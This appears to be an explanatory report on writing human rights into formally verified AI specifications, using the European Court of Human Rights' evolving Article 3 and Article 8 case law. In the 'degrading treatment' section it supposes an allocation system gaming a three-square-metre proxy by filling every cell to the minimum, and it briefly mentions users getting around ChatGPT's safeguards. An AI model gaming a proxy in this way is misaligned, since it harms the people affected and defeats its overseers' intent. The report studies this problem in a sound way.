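# Changing interpretations of human rights and fixed formal rules in AI specifications

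## What would it mean to write a human right into a machine-checked specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written specification. Engineers apply it to aircraft controllers, microchips and security software. Some researchers want to extend it to powerful AI systems, and others have proposed human rights as limits that such systems should never cross. These ideas are hard to combine because a proof needs a rule with a fixed meaning, while courts and expert committees continue to decide what a human right requires for as long as the treaty containing it is in force.

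### The treaty and its case law

A human rights treaty is an agreement in which states promise to secure certain rights to the people under their authority. The main European one is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights. Its first article binds the states that have joined. Someone who believes that one of these states has violated their rights can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. Article 32 gives the Court jurisdiction over all questions of interpretation and application that reach it. The United Nations has its own human rights treaties, each monitored by a committee of independent experts called a treaty body. In this report, "interpreters" are courts and committees of this sort, and a "reading" is what one of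 them takes a right to mean at a given date.

The Convention binds states, not machines or the companies that build them. If a prison service lets software assign prisoners to cells and the outcome violates the Convention, the state is responsible. The Convention may still affect private developers indirectly, since states also have a duty to pass protective legislation. But a designer who writes a Convention right into an AI system's specification is applying the content of a state's duty to a system that the treaty does not bind.

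Article 3 shows how little of a right's content is in the treaty itself. Its single sentence forbids subjecting anyone "to torture or to inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". Under Article 15, a state may not suspend this prohibition even in war or public emergency. The Convention defines none of Article 3's terms, so the Court's judgments give them their content. The registry's summary of those judgments, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), is 44 pages long and does not bind the judges.

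According to that guide, ill-treatment must generally reach a minimum level of severity before Article 3 applies. That level depends on all the circumstances, such as how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects on the victim, and in some cases the victim's sex, age and health. Treatment is degrading when it humiliates or debases a person, shows a lack of respect for human dignity, or arouses feelings of fear, anguish or inferiority capable of breaking the person's resistance. An intention to humiliate counts towards a violation, but there can be a violation without it.

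Lawyers learn what counts as degrading treatment by comparing many cases, which are more instructive than the definition. The Court found degrading treatment when prison staff forcibly shaved a prisoner's head without justification, when officers kept a person handcuffed on a bus for about twenty hours during a deportation, and when a strip search came with humiliating remarks. But when prison officers strip-searched visitors discourteously, though without verbal abuse or physical contact, the Court held that the treatment fell short of Article 3 and breached only the right to private life.

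### Three components and a certificate

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches for proving properties of AI systems, not just testing them. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification uses the same mathematical vocabulary to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier then certifies that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and anyone can audit the certificate.

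An appendix to the paper defines this formally. The AI system is a policy π, which determines how it acts after any history of observations and actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no forbidden state ever occurs. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range.

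A certificate proves that a particular system meets a particular specification, given a particular world model. If any of the three changes, the resulting statement is different and needs its own proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to discount a guarantee for errors in the world model. If the verifier has proved a specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, which is low for a guarantee. The formula has no matching term for a specification that misstates what people wanted. The paper does suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, where nobody can write one adequate version. Still, the mathematics alone cannot detect a wrong specification,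 because the proof works just as well for a wrong specification as for a right one.

### "Degrading treatment" as a predicate

In this setting, a predicate is a condition that is either true or false in any state of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that "harm" is a vague predicate because people disagree in edge cases about whether someone has suffered it. "Degrading" is vague for the same reason.

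Imagine an AI system that assigns prisoners to shared cells. Its engineers look for something in the case law that a computer can check, and they find a number: three square metres of floor space per person. Their world model records the floor area of each cell and who is in it, and they write:

*Degrading(p, s) is true exactly when, in state s, prisoner p is in a shared cell whose floor area divided by its number of occupants is less than 3 square metres.*

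The specification then requires that Degrading(p, s) be false for every prisoner p in every state s that the system can bring about, which is a condition a verifier can check.

Even the definition of "area" involves a legal decision. The Court excludes the in-cell toilet from the calculation but includes the floor under the furniture. If three prisoners share a cell of 9.5 square metres, one of which is taken up by the toilet, they have 3.17 square metres each if the engineers count the toilet and 2.83 if they do not. The same cell can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the area entered in the database includes the toilet.

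A larger problem is that the predicate does not match the reading of the European Court of Human Rights. In *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), the Court held that less than three square metres raises a strong presumption of a violation, which the government may rebut. According to the Court's guide to prisoners' rights, the government must normally show that the shortfalls were short, occasional and minor, that the prisoner had enough freedom of movement and adequate activities outside the cell, and that the prison was generally appropriate, with nothing else making conditions worse. Between three and four square metres there is no such presumption, but the Court will find a violation if the cramped space is combined with other bad conditions, such as poor ventilation or a toilet without privacy.

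The engineers' rule is therefore too strict in some cases and too lax in others. It prohibits conditions like those in *Fetisov and Others v. Russia*, where a prisoner had about two square metres for nineteen days and the Court considered the presumption rebutted. It allows the system to keep someone for years in an unventilated cell with an open toilet, as long as each occupant has 3.1 square metres.

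The engineers could repair the specification by adding to the model how many days each shortfall in space lasts, how long prisoners spend outside their cells, and the state of the air, the light and the plumbing. But then "short", "minor", "adequate" and "appropriate" would each need a cut-off, and the judgments supply only examples. If the engineers settle on twenty days as "short", they have made a legal rule that no court has made. The judges in *Muršić* said that they could not determine "once and for all" how many square metres a detainee needs, and that a finding under Article 3 "cannot be reduced to a numerical calculation".

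Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for a complex idea may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a system uses the stand-in as a target, a phenomenon known as Goodhart's law. If a specification set a minimum of three square metres per prisoner, an allocation system told to house as many people as possible would fill every cell until each prisoner had just over the minimum. A prison governor could do the same, but a court reviewing the prison afterwards would consider its conditions as a whole.

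Another way to write the rule is to keep the logic at the top level and use a trained neural network to classify which states count as degrading. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications of this type in the middle of their scale, well above a plain-language rule that a black-box AI system interprets. The rule no longer states explicit cut-offs, but somebody's training data now shapes what counts as degrading, and the proof is about degradation as the network classifies it.

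### Why rights, then?

A right is meant to protect a person from grave harm even when that harm would bring small gains to many others. Instead of following a specified right, an AI system could learn what people want and satisfy those preferences as far as possible. But any simple way of adding up preferences lets enough small gains outweigh a grave harm to one person. For example, small savings for enough taxpayers could outweigh the harm of squeezing a fourth prisoner into a cell.

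In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that negative rights constrain how an AI system pursues its other goals. Negative rights protect a person from interference, such as torture, rather than entitling them to something, such as an education. By default, these rights prevail when they conflict with the system's other goals, however much its owner would gain otherwise. An adjudication system would decide what complies.

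This description suits some rights better than others. The Council of Europe's *The obligation to respect human rights* distinguishes absolute rights, which allow no exceptions, from qualified rights, with which a state may interfere to protect other people or the wider public interest. Article 3 is absolute. Article 8, on private and family life, is qualified, and it lists the economic well-being of the country among the permissible grounds for interference. A specification of Article 8 would therefore have to contain the weighing that rights were supposed to rule out. Article 3 also requires judgement about circumstances, because the severity test depends on them, and its limit is absolute only once an interpreter has decided that the treatment falls under the article's wording.

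Rights of this kind are also attractive because many governments have already accepted them, at least formally. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety specification should ideally come out of collective deliberation, which is how human rights treaties are made. Bajgar and Horenovsky find comparable protections in the Chinese constitution and in the African and American regional treaties. They rely on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and politics agree on certain protections without agreeing on the reasons. They also expect governments to accept limits on AI systems more readily than limits on themselves, because not even an authoritarian regime wants machines violating people's rights in its streets. That is plausible, but it is a guess about governments' interests, and a regime might well want machines that violate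 rights on its orders.

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) likewise points to support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and considers several objections. Critics such as the historian Samuel Moyn hold that the language of rights leaves out collective goods and the fair distribution of wealth. The paper largely concedes this, and answers that respect for rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. Others regard human rights as a Western imposition or a cover for imperialism. The paper replies that Western states have used rights talk for their own ends, but that anti-colonial movements used it against them and people from the global South helped build the institutions that enforce these rights.

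That is good evidence that the idea of human rights has wide support, but much weaker evidence of agreement about what any particular right requires. Bajgar and Horenovsky quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observed that the drafters of charters keep them abstract to promote agreement, and so leave disputes about substance and scope for later. A machine-checked specification would have to settle those disputes, because a verifier can't check a right stated only in the abstract.

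### The written rule and the later ruling

This work is still at the proposal stage. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating computer code to screening orders for synthetic DNA, but none uses a human right as its specification. Bajgar and Horenovsky say they offer no concrete technical solution. Neither paper reports that anyone has verified a large AI system against a human rights specification.

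If somebody built a machine-checked specification of a human right, its certificate would show that a system satisfies the rule as the engineers wrote it. The right's interpreters would still decide what the right means. The Strasbourg Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument", to be read in light of present-day conditions. It is not formally bound by its own earlier judgments, although it says that it should not depart from them without good reason.

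The Court's rulings on police force show how far the meaning of a right can change while its wording stays the same. Until 2015 the Court applied the severity test to police officers as it did to everyone else. In 2007 it held that four hours in handcuffs, with no injury and no lasting mental effect, did not reach the threshold. The European Court of Human Rights' *The minimum level of severity test in light of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2024) explains that, since *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), the Court has asked whether law-enforcement officers' force against a person under their control was strictly necessary because of that person's own conduct, rather than how severe it was. In 2020 the Court held that a slap in the face during the arrest of a minor was enough for a violation.

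Suppose a manufacturer had proved in 2014 that its security robot never inflicts suffering above the threshold of severity. Its specification could be called a frozen encoding, a formal rule that fixes one reading of a right and has no built-in way to follow later ones. The proof would remain correct after *Bouyid*, but the specification would still allow the robot to slap people.

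## How does the European Court change what a right means?

### The birching of Anthony Tyrer

The European Court first called the Convention a "living instrument" in a case about a schoolboy on the Isle of Man. In March 1972 Anthony Tyrer, who was 15, pleaded guilty to assaulting a senior pupil at his school, and a juvenile court sentenced him to three strokes of the birch. On the day he lost his appeal, two policemen held him over a table, with his trousers and underpants down, while a third beat him. The strokes raised his skin without cutting it, and he was sore for about a week and a half.

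In *Case of Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights found that the boy's punishment was neither torture nor inhuman punishment, because the suffering was not severe enough. But the judges held by six votes to one that it was degrading punishment and therefore breached Article 3. Any criminal sentence humiliates to some extent, but here officials had gone further and treated the boy "as an object in the power of the authorities".

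The island's government argued that birching did not outrage local opinion. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 in 1977 to keep it, and a petition in its favour had 31,000 signatures, on an island with about 45,000 voters. The judges replied that the Convention was a living instrument and that they had to read it "in the light of present-day conditions". They said they could not help being influenced by the penal standards that member states of the Council of Europe commonly accepted, and the great majority of those states did not use judicial corporal punishment.

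The judges were making a choice, as Lawson (2020) pointed out in *A Living Instrument*, although they wrote as if they were stating a fact. They credited the point to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined applications before they reached the Court. The Commission's delegate had made it at the hearing, but the Commission's written opinion did not mention it. The Commission had condemned the birching by fourteen votes to one simply because it found the practice obviously humiliating. The judges could therefore probably have decided *Tyrer* without the method they announced in it.

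### The rules for reading a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out general rules for interpreting treaties. Interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also take account of what the parties have later agreed and done. They may use the drafting records to confirm the meaning, or to settle it if the words remain ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. If official texts in different languages diverge, interpreters look for the meaning that best reconciles them. The European Court said in *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975) that these rules would guide it, although they were not yet in force.

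The rules do not specify whether a word's ordinary meaning is the one it had when the states signed or the one it has now. Reading a treaty by what its words mean today is called evolutive interpretation. Theil (2017) defends the practice in *Is the 'Living Instrument' Approach of the European Court of Human Rights* and points out that the International Court of Justice uses it too. In 2009, that court interpreted an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate a river for the purposes of commerce, and held that commerce now includes carrying tourists. The judges reasoned that when states put a general term into a treaty with no end date, they presumably expect its meaning to develop.

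The Strasbourg judges have added their own principles of interpretation. One is that some of the Convention's terms are autonomous concepts, whose meaning does not depend on national law. In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), they held that a case can involve a "criminal charge", and so require a fair trial, even if national law calls it disciplinary. Otherwise a state could avoid its duties by reclassifying an offence.

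The Court also interprets rights to make them "practical and effective" instead of "theoretical and illusory". Lawson gives the example of *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005), which concerned the Court's interim measures, such as a request not to extradite someone while his case is pending. The Convention does not mention such measures, but the Court held that a state that ignores one violates the right to apply to the Court, because a judgment may come too late to help someone the state has already extradited.

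How far the Court extends a right often depends on whether it finds a European consensus, meaning a degree of agreement among the member states' laws. Where it finds little agreement, it leaves national authorities a wide margin of appreciation, its term for their discretion. As more states change their laws, the margin can narrow for those that have not.

When a Chamber of seven judges sees that a new reading might contradict an earlier judgment, it can pass the case to the Grand Chamber of seventeen. In *Cossey v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1990) required "cogent reasons" for departing from a precedent, because following precedents serves legal certainty. One such reason is to keep the Convention in line with changes in society. The judges did not say how much change is enough, and they disagreed about it for sixteen years in a series of British cases about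 transgender people.

### From *Rees* to *Goodwin*

English law determined a person's sex by chromosomes, gonads and genitals at birth. The National Health Service provided gender reassignment surgery, and transgender people could change their names, passports and driving licences, but not the sex on their birth certificates. The law still treated a trans woman as a man for purposes such as marriage and pensions.

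In *Rees v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1986) heard a trans man's complaint that the state's refusal to change the sex on his birth certificate violated Article 8, on private life, and Article 12, on marriage. The judges had to decide whether "respect" for private life required the state to change its system of records. They said this depended on a fair balance between the interests of the individual and those of the community. Some European states let people change their legal sex, on varying conditions, while others did not. Because there was "little common ground", the judges gave states a wide margin of appreciation, or discretion, and found no violation of Article 8 by twelve votes to three. They unanimously found no violation of Article 12, which they read as referring to "traditional marriage between persons of opposite biological sex". But they added that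 the need for legal measures should be kept under review as science and society developed.

Caroline Cossey, a trans woman, wanted to marry a man, and the Registrar General told her the marriage would be void. The judges saw no relevant difference between her case and Mr Rees's, so they had to decide whether to abandon their earlier ruling. They kept it in *Cossey*, by ten votes to eight on Article 8 and fourteen to four on Article 12. They knew of no significant scientific developments, surgery still did not give a person all the biological characteristics of the other sex, and national laws remained diverse.

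Judge Martens, dissenting in *Cossey*, argued that *Rees* had been wrong, or at least that present-day conditions called for a different decision. The first ground for overruling *Rees* implies that the United Kingdom had violated Mr Rees's rights in 1986, whereas under the second, the same British law could have complied with the Convention in 1986 and violated it in 1990.

By 1998 national laws had clearly shifted towards recognising transgender people's change of gender. In *Sheffield and Horsham v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a survey by Liberty, a British campaign group. On the dissenting judges' count, 23 of the 37 states surveyed let transgender people change their birth certificates after surgery, and only four expressly prohibited it. The Court still found no violation of Article 8, by eleven votes to nine, or of Article 12, by eighteen votes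 to two. The majority considered that states had no common approach to the consequences of recognition, for example in the law on marriage, parentage and privacy. Seven of the dissenters answered in a joint opinion that nobody could expect uniformity on such matters, and that the general trend towards recognition was enough. Both groups relied on the same survey but disagreed about what states had to agree on before there was a consensus.

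Judge Freeland, one of the eleven, wrote that he had voted with the majority "after much hesitation". He warned that continued British inaction, together with developments elsewhere, could tilt the balance the other way.

Four years later, in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002), all seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber found violations of both articles. Goodwin, a trans woman, had to pay National Insurance contributions until she was 65, like a man, while other women stopped at 60. Liberty's new survey found that the number of European states giving full recognition had not increased since 1998, though there had been progress in other parts of the world. The judges accepted that European states still had no common approach to the consequences of recognition, but gave more weight to the continuing international trend towards it. Surgery still could not change a person's chromosomes,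 but the judges no longer treated chromosomes as decisive. They also found that the government had not shown that changing the law would cause substantial harm to the public interest.

Article 12 begins "Men and women of marriageable age have the right to marry". In 1986 the Court took "men and women" to be biological categories. In 2002, with the wording unchanged, it held that the terms no longer had to be defined by purely biological criteria, because medicine and society had changed. The UK Parliament passed the Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

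Suppose engineers in 1998 had tried to formalise the Court's method as well as its current reading, with a rule that recognition becomes a duty once a certain share of European states grant it. No threshold would have given the right answer in both cases, because the Court's answer had changed by 2002 even though the share had not risen. The judges had changed how much weight they gave each kind of evidence, and they had no formula for doing so.

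### Torture and climate change

The Court can also raise a standard without counting national laws. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, three months before *Tyrer*, it held that British interrogators had inflicted inhuman and degrading treatment, but not torture, when they hooded detainees, deprived them of sleep and forced them to stand against a wall. The Court reserves the word "torture" for the worst treatment, and a finding of torture carries a special stigma.

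In 1991 French police assaulted Ahmed Selmouni in custody. The Council of Europe's *Prohibition of torture* records that the physical and mental violence caused "severe" pain and was very serious and cruel. In *Selmouni v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights (1999) held unanimously that this was torture. The judges added that acts the Court had previously classified as inhuman and degrading could count as torture in future, because an "increasingly high standard" of protection required "greater firmness". This statement is the best evidence that the threshold had moved, because the facts differed from those of the Irish case.

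Lawson takes this passage to imply that present-day conditions can raise standards but never lower them, though he does not pursue the question. The member states' 2026 declaration on migration has since made it urgent.

Lawson also distinguishes cases where the Court follows a trend in national laws from cases where it responds to a new threat, such as mass surveillance. Climate change is a threat of this kind. An association of older Swiss women complained that their government was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about it. Article 8 does not mention the environment, but the Court had already applied it to air pollution, aircraft noise and cyanide in water. Those cases involved a local source of harm and people who lived near it, whereas greenhouse gases come from everywhere and no single state can stop the warming.

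In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It read the article as including a right to effective protection by the state from serious effects of climate change on life, health and quality of life. States must set targets and a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, and then act on them. They have wide discretion in choosing the means but much less in deciding whether to pursue the goal. Switzerland had not quantified its remaining emissions, for example in a carbon budget, and had missed an earlier target. The judges also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had violated Article 6 by denying the applicant association proper access to a court. Judge Eicke, who dissented on Article 8, argued that the majority had exceeded the limits of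 evolutive interpretation.

In declarations adopted in June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament accused the Court of judicial activism and said they saw no reason for further measures. But a Grand Chamber judgment is final. The Committee of Ministers, where the member states' governments supervise compliance, considered Switzerland's implementation insufficient and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

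### Law-making without consent?

Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge who dissented alone in *Tyrer*, made a complaint similar to Judge Eicke's in the 1970s, and two senior British judges, Lord Hoffmann and Lord Sumption, later took it up. They argue that a treaty binds a state only to what the state accepted, and that in 1950 the states accepted a particular set of rights as people then understood them. In their view, the Court has since added to those rights without the states' consent, and has therefore made law without authority.

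States are bound only by what they agreed to. Theil points out that they agreed to Article 32, which makes the Court the Convention's interpreter, and Article 46, which obliges them to comply with final judgments against them. A state must therefore obey a ruling it considers wrong, but this does not show that the ruling is right, since a court with final authority can still misread a text.

The states' intentions in 1950 are harder to establish. Hoffmann wrote in 1999 that Britain had joined to set an example to others and to protect rights that were "not culturally determined but reflected our common humanity". Kevin Mangan, who dissented from the Commission's opinion in *Tyrer*, thought the Court should keep to what the parties had agreed to curb. He would have determined this from the practices of the time and the "really great evils" the Convention was mainly directed against.

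Theil found no discussion in the drafting records of how judges should interpret the rights. The negotiators argued about whether to define the rights in detail and whether to have a court at all. The British delegate, Samuel Hoare, wanted detailed definitions so that states would know "the precise extent of their undertakings". This helps the critics more than Theil allows, because someone who wants to know exactly what he is promising hardly expects judges to extend the promise later. However, the negotiators then adopted phrases as vague as "degrading treatment" and "private life", and one delegation's aims do not establish the common intention of all the delegations.

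The legal philosopher George Letsas, whose work Theil discusses, distinguishes the drafters' abstract intentions, such as protecting freedom of association, from their concrete intentions about what that freedom covers. He borrows this distinction from Ronald Dworkin. The drafters considered a clause against forcing anyone to join an association, but left it out. In *Young, James and Webster v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the Court nevertheless ruled in favour of three workers whose employer had dismissed them for not joining a trade union. That decision is consistent with the abstract intention but hard to reconcile with the concrete one.

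Theil doubts that anyone can reliably separate the two or show which the drafters thought more important. A judge could always choose whichever intention supports the result they want. Letsas sees the same difficulty and concludes that interpreters must decide what moral purpose the treaty serves before they can tell how much the drafters' intentions matter.

Sumption's main evidence that the Court has added new obligations is its reading of Article 8. He regards the article as a straightforward protection against surveillance by totalitarian states, and argues that the Court has stretched it to cover other matters, including deportation, abortion, assisted suicide and the law of landlord and tenant. Letsas answers that the article protects "everyone", and Theil argues that its terms are too open to limit it to surveillance.

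In his opinion in *Tyrer*, Fitzmaurice accepted that Article 3 does not define its terms, so the Court must find their meaning outside the text. He objected that his colleagues had moved from thinking birching undesirable to calling it degrading, and so had used the article for "indirect penal reform". He also admitted that his view might owe something to his schooldays, when beatings were routine and he could not remember any boy feeling degraded. Because the text does not supply the meaning, the Court's critics must also choose a source for it, such as the attitudes of 1950 or a judge's own sense of what humiliates people.

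The claim that states never consented to this method is the weakest part of the argument. Until 1998 a state could decide whether to let individuals take it to the Court. Margaret Thatcher's government renewed Britain's acceptance of such cases in 1981, three years after *Tyrer*. In 1997 another British government said in a policy paper that it hoped British judges would contribute to the Convention's "dynamic and evolving interpretation". Lawson adds that 29 states joined after *Tyrer*, when the doctrine was public knowledge.

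These facts are good evidence that states accepted the method, but not that they accepted every result. A state cannot reject one reading and keep the rest of the treaty, so if it dislikes a reading, it has to persuade the other states to amend the Convention or leave. After the Court held in *Hirst v. the United Kingdom* (2005) that a blanket ban on voting by prisoners violated the Convention, the United Kingdom did neither and kept its law unchanged for more than a decade.

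The critics also have a democratic argument, which would apply even if the method were lawful. Sumption believes that rights in a democracy are legitimate only if the community recognises them to some degree. Letsas replies that the states asked the Court to protect "whatever human rights people in fact have", including those that a majority would deny. Small minorities, such as transgender people in the 1980s, have little hope of changing the law through elections. But this reply depends on judges being good at finding out which rights people have. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron sees no reason to think they are better at this than elected legislatures. He argues that when citizens disagree about rights in good faith, letting judges decide denies them an equal say.

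Theil answers that Waldron was writing about courts and legislatures within one well-functioning democracy. In Strasbourg, both sides have democratic arguments, because elected governments joined the system and kept supporting it. Theil defends only the legality of the living instrument doctrine, leaving aside its wider legitimacy, and accepts that the Court may have overstepped its limits in other ways.

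The European Court's method of reinterpreting rights seems legally sound. The objection that states never consented to the new meanings seems more persuasive against particular rulings than against the method itself. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, for example, the judges drew detailed duties from a general phrase.

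## Can reinterpretation narrow a right as well as widen it?

Article 3 of the Convention does not mention deportation, but the Court read a limit on it into the article in *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), when it held that Britain would violate Article 3 by extraditing a murder suspect to face death row in Virginia. Under this limit, which lawyers call non-refoulement, a state may not send anyone to a place where they face a real risk of torture or of inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court kept widening the ban for about 25 years. In 2025 a group of governments publicly demanded a change of direction, and in November 2026 the Grand Chamber gave them part of what they wanted.

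### From an open letter to a declaration

The legal scholar Daniel Thym describes the widening in *Four Scenarios and a Proposal for the Future* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), for example, the Court applied the ban to transfers of asylum seekers between European states and read it as covering extreme material poverty. At other times the judges followed the governments. In the mid-2000s the EU's member states unanimously agreed to protect people fleeing indiscriminate violence in civil wars, and the Court later brought such violence firmly within Article 3. Thym calls this a "lock-in" effect, because a policy governments had chosen became a human right, and governments that later changed their minds could no longer repeal it.

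In May 2025 nine heads of state or government, led by those of Italy and Denmark, published an open letter about the Court. *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* (Gauci, 2026) recounts their argument that the Court had extended the Convention beyond its original intentions, particularly on extradition and migration, and so protected the "wrong people". On 10 December 2025, at an informal conference of Council of Europe ministers, 27 of the 46 member states issued a joint statement calling for greater clarity and a rebalancing of rights. The Committee of Ministers asked its steering committee on human rights to prepare a text that might suit everyone.

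That steering committee collected what the Court had said about states' authority to control migration. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, calls this a masterpiece of institutional diplomacy because it put the governments' complaints into words the judges had already accepted. All 46 states adopted the Chișinău Declaration by consensus in Moldova's capital on 15 May 2026.

### Present-day conditions as a reason for restraint

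The nine leaders had accused the Court of departing from the Convention's original meaning. In the Council of Europe's *Déclaration de Chişinău* (2026), the states did not repeat that complaint. They adopted the living instrument doctrine, which the Court uses to justify departing from original meanings, but drew different conclusions from it.

In paragraph 12 the states declare that the Court interprets the Convention authentically, under the Vienna Convention's rules, as a living instrument that takes account of present-day conditions and remains applicable to new challenges. This alone adds little to what the judges said about birching in *Tyrer* in 1978. Paragraph 16 shows that the conditions the states had in mind were migration pressures that the drafters could not foresee, or that have changed considerably since. The states warn that the public may lose confidence in the Convention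 system if nobody deals with these properly. The present-day conditions here are difficulties that governments face, whereas in *Tyrer* they were penal standards that had become milder.

The states affirm that the prohibition in Article 3 is absolute, and argue in paragraph 23 that it therefore concerns only the gravest ill-treatment. They conclude that the minimum level of severity must remain high and constant and must not constrain expulsions unnecessarily. The paragraph ends with the Court's usual formula, that the minimum level is relative and depends on all the circumstances. A constant threshold fits badly with *Selmouni*, in which the judges expected the standard of protection to keep rising, although they were discussing the line between torture and lesser ill-treatment. It also fits badly with the rest of the Declaration, in which the states want other parts of the Convention to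 adapt to new conditions.

Paragraphs 37 to 40 deal with what the states call the instrumentalisation of migration, in which a state or other hostile actor deliberately facilitates, encourages or exploits migration, sometimes by force, to put pressure on another state or destabilise it. In paragraph 38 they accept that migrants caught up in this keep their rights, subject to permitted limitations, but add that the conduct of people who try to cross a border irregularly may affect whether a state has met some of its obligations. In paragraph 39 they invoke the Court's idea of a democracy capable of defending itself, and insist that hostile actors must not abuse the Convention system. In paragraph 40 they return to the living instrument, saying that any assessment of the authorities' actions must consider the concrete context. They look forward to guidance from the Court, which already had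 three cases about Belarus awaiting judgment.

Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* describes this as a slightly unusual way to invoke the doctrine, which lawyers normally use to justify more expansive readings. Thym calls it "reversed dynamism" and regards it as a legitimate use of the doctrine. Judges widened migrants' rights by adapting the Convention to present conditions, and in his view that method also allows them to narrow those rights. He adds that the Court describes the Convention as a constitutional instrument, and that constitutions do more than protect individuals.

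On the other side, a post on Strasbourg Observers (2025) describes this use of the doctrine as "an instrument for retrogression, if attitudes evolve against human rights". The Convention's preamble gives that worry some support, because it refers to the "further realisation" of human rights as well as their maintenance, but Theil found the preamble inconclusive for either side. A better objection is that people need rights most when attitudes turn against them. If judges weaken a right whenever governments agree that it has become inconvenient, the right offers little protection against those governments. This objection is weaker when governments face a new problem, and much of what the Grand Chamber had to decide was whether Belarus had created one.

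### Legal weight

The Declaration does not amend the Convention. To amend it, the states would have to negotiate and ratify a protocol, which Thym had recommended in December 2025. He argued that a binding protocol on how to interpret the Convention's migration provisions would be the legally sound way to reverse earlier rulings, while another declaration would bring governments mostly symbolic victories.

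A non-binding text can still affect how a treaty is interpreted. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties about what a treaty means, and any subsequent practice that establishes such an agreement. There is a respectable case for treating the Declaration as a subsequent agreement, because every party to the Convention joined the consensus and the text is about interpretation. Gauci notes that earlier declarations dealt with institutions and procedure, whereas this one addresses the substance of the rights.

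It is hard to identify an interpretation that the states agreed on. They declared that instrumentalised migrants have rights and that the migrants' conduct may be relevant, but they did not settle how that conduct affects those rights, and they asked the Court for guidance. According to Gauci, some governments also denied trying to direct the judges. At most, the states agreed on general propositions, nearly all of which the Court had already accepted.

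The argument from practice is even weaker, because three states returning people across one border does not establish what 46 states agree the treaty means. Theil had earlier concluded that domestic readings of the Convention cannot support a restrictive interpretation of it in international law. Even a clear subsequent agreement is only one of several things that interpreters must take into account, and Thym accepts that the Court decides how much the Declaration counts.

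The Declaration does carry political weight. Most of the commentators whose views Gauci summarises saw it as an encroachment on judicial independence, especially because relevant cases were pending. Thym wrote of a real risk that states, including the United Kingdom, would withdraw from the Convention.

### The Belarus judgments

From 2021 the Belarusian authorities encouraged, helped or forced migrants to cross into neighbouring states to destabilise those states. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania responded with pushbacks, returning people across the border without examining their claims for protection. Latvia declared an emergency in its border regions in August 2021. Its Order 518 required the immediate return of people who crossed irregularly and permitted physical force, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Landmark hearings at the Grand Chamber*.

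Three groups of migrants complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had returned them to Belarus without examining their requests for protection, and that this had exposed them to ill-treatment there and in their home countries. According to the Court's *Grand Chamber hearings concerning Latvia, Lithuania and Poland* (2025), the applicants in the Polish case were 32 Afghans, who said they had fled the Taliban and who were stranded in a makeshift camp on the border from August to October 2021. The applicants in the Latvian case were Iraqi Kurds, including children, and those in the Lithuanian case were four Cubans who had tried repeatedly to cross the border.

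The Grand Chamber decided all three cases on 24 November 2026: *A.R. and Others v. Poland* (the Afghans), *H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (the Iraqi Kurds) and *C.O.C.G. and Others v. Lithuania* (the Cubans). According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), the judges started from the right of states to control entry and even to close their borders completely. They then restated the ban on removing anyone when there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a real risk of ill-treatment. That ban also protects people who entered illegally as part of a hostile state's plan. But the judges held that returning someone to the state behind such a plan does not in itself violate Article 3.

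In this situation, Article 3 requires the authorities to identify people at particular risk before removing anyone. Some are evidently vulnerable, for example because of age, ill health or disability. Others have a specific basis for claiming that removal would evidently expose them to a real and immediate threat to life or risk of ill-treatment severe enough for Article 3. This second group must produce whatever evidence can reasonably be expected of them in the circumstances. The judges acknowledged that evidence is hard to gather at such a border and promised to be attentive to valid reasons for not having any.

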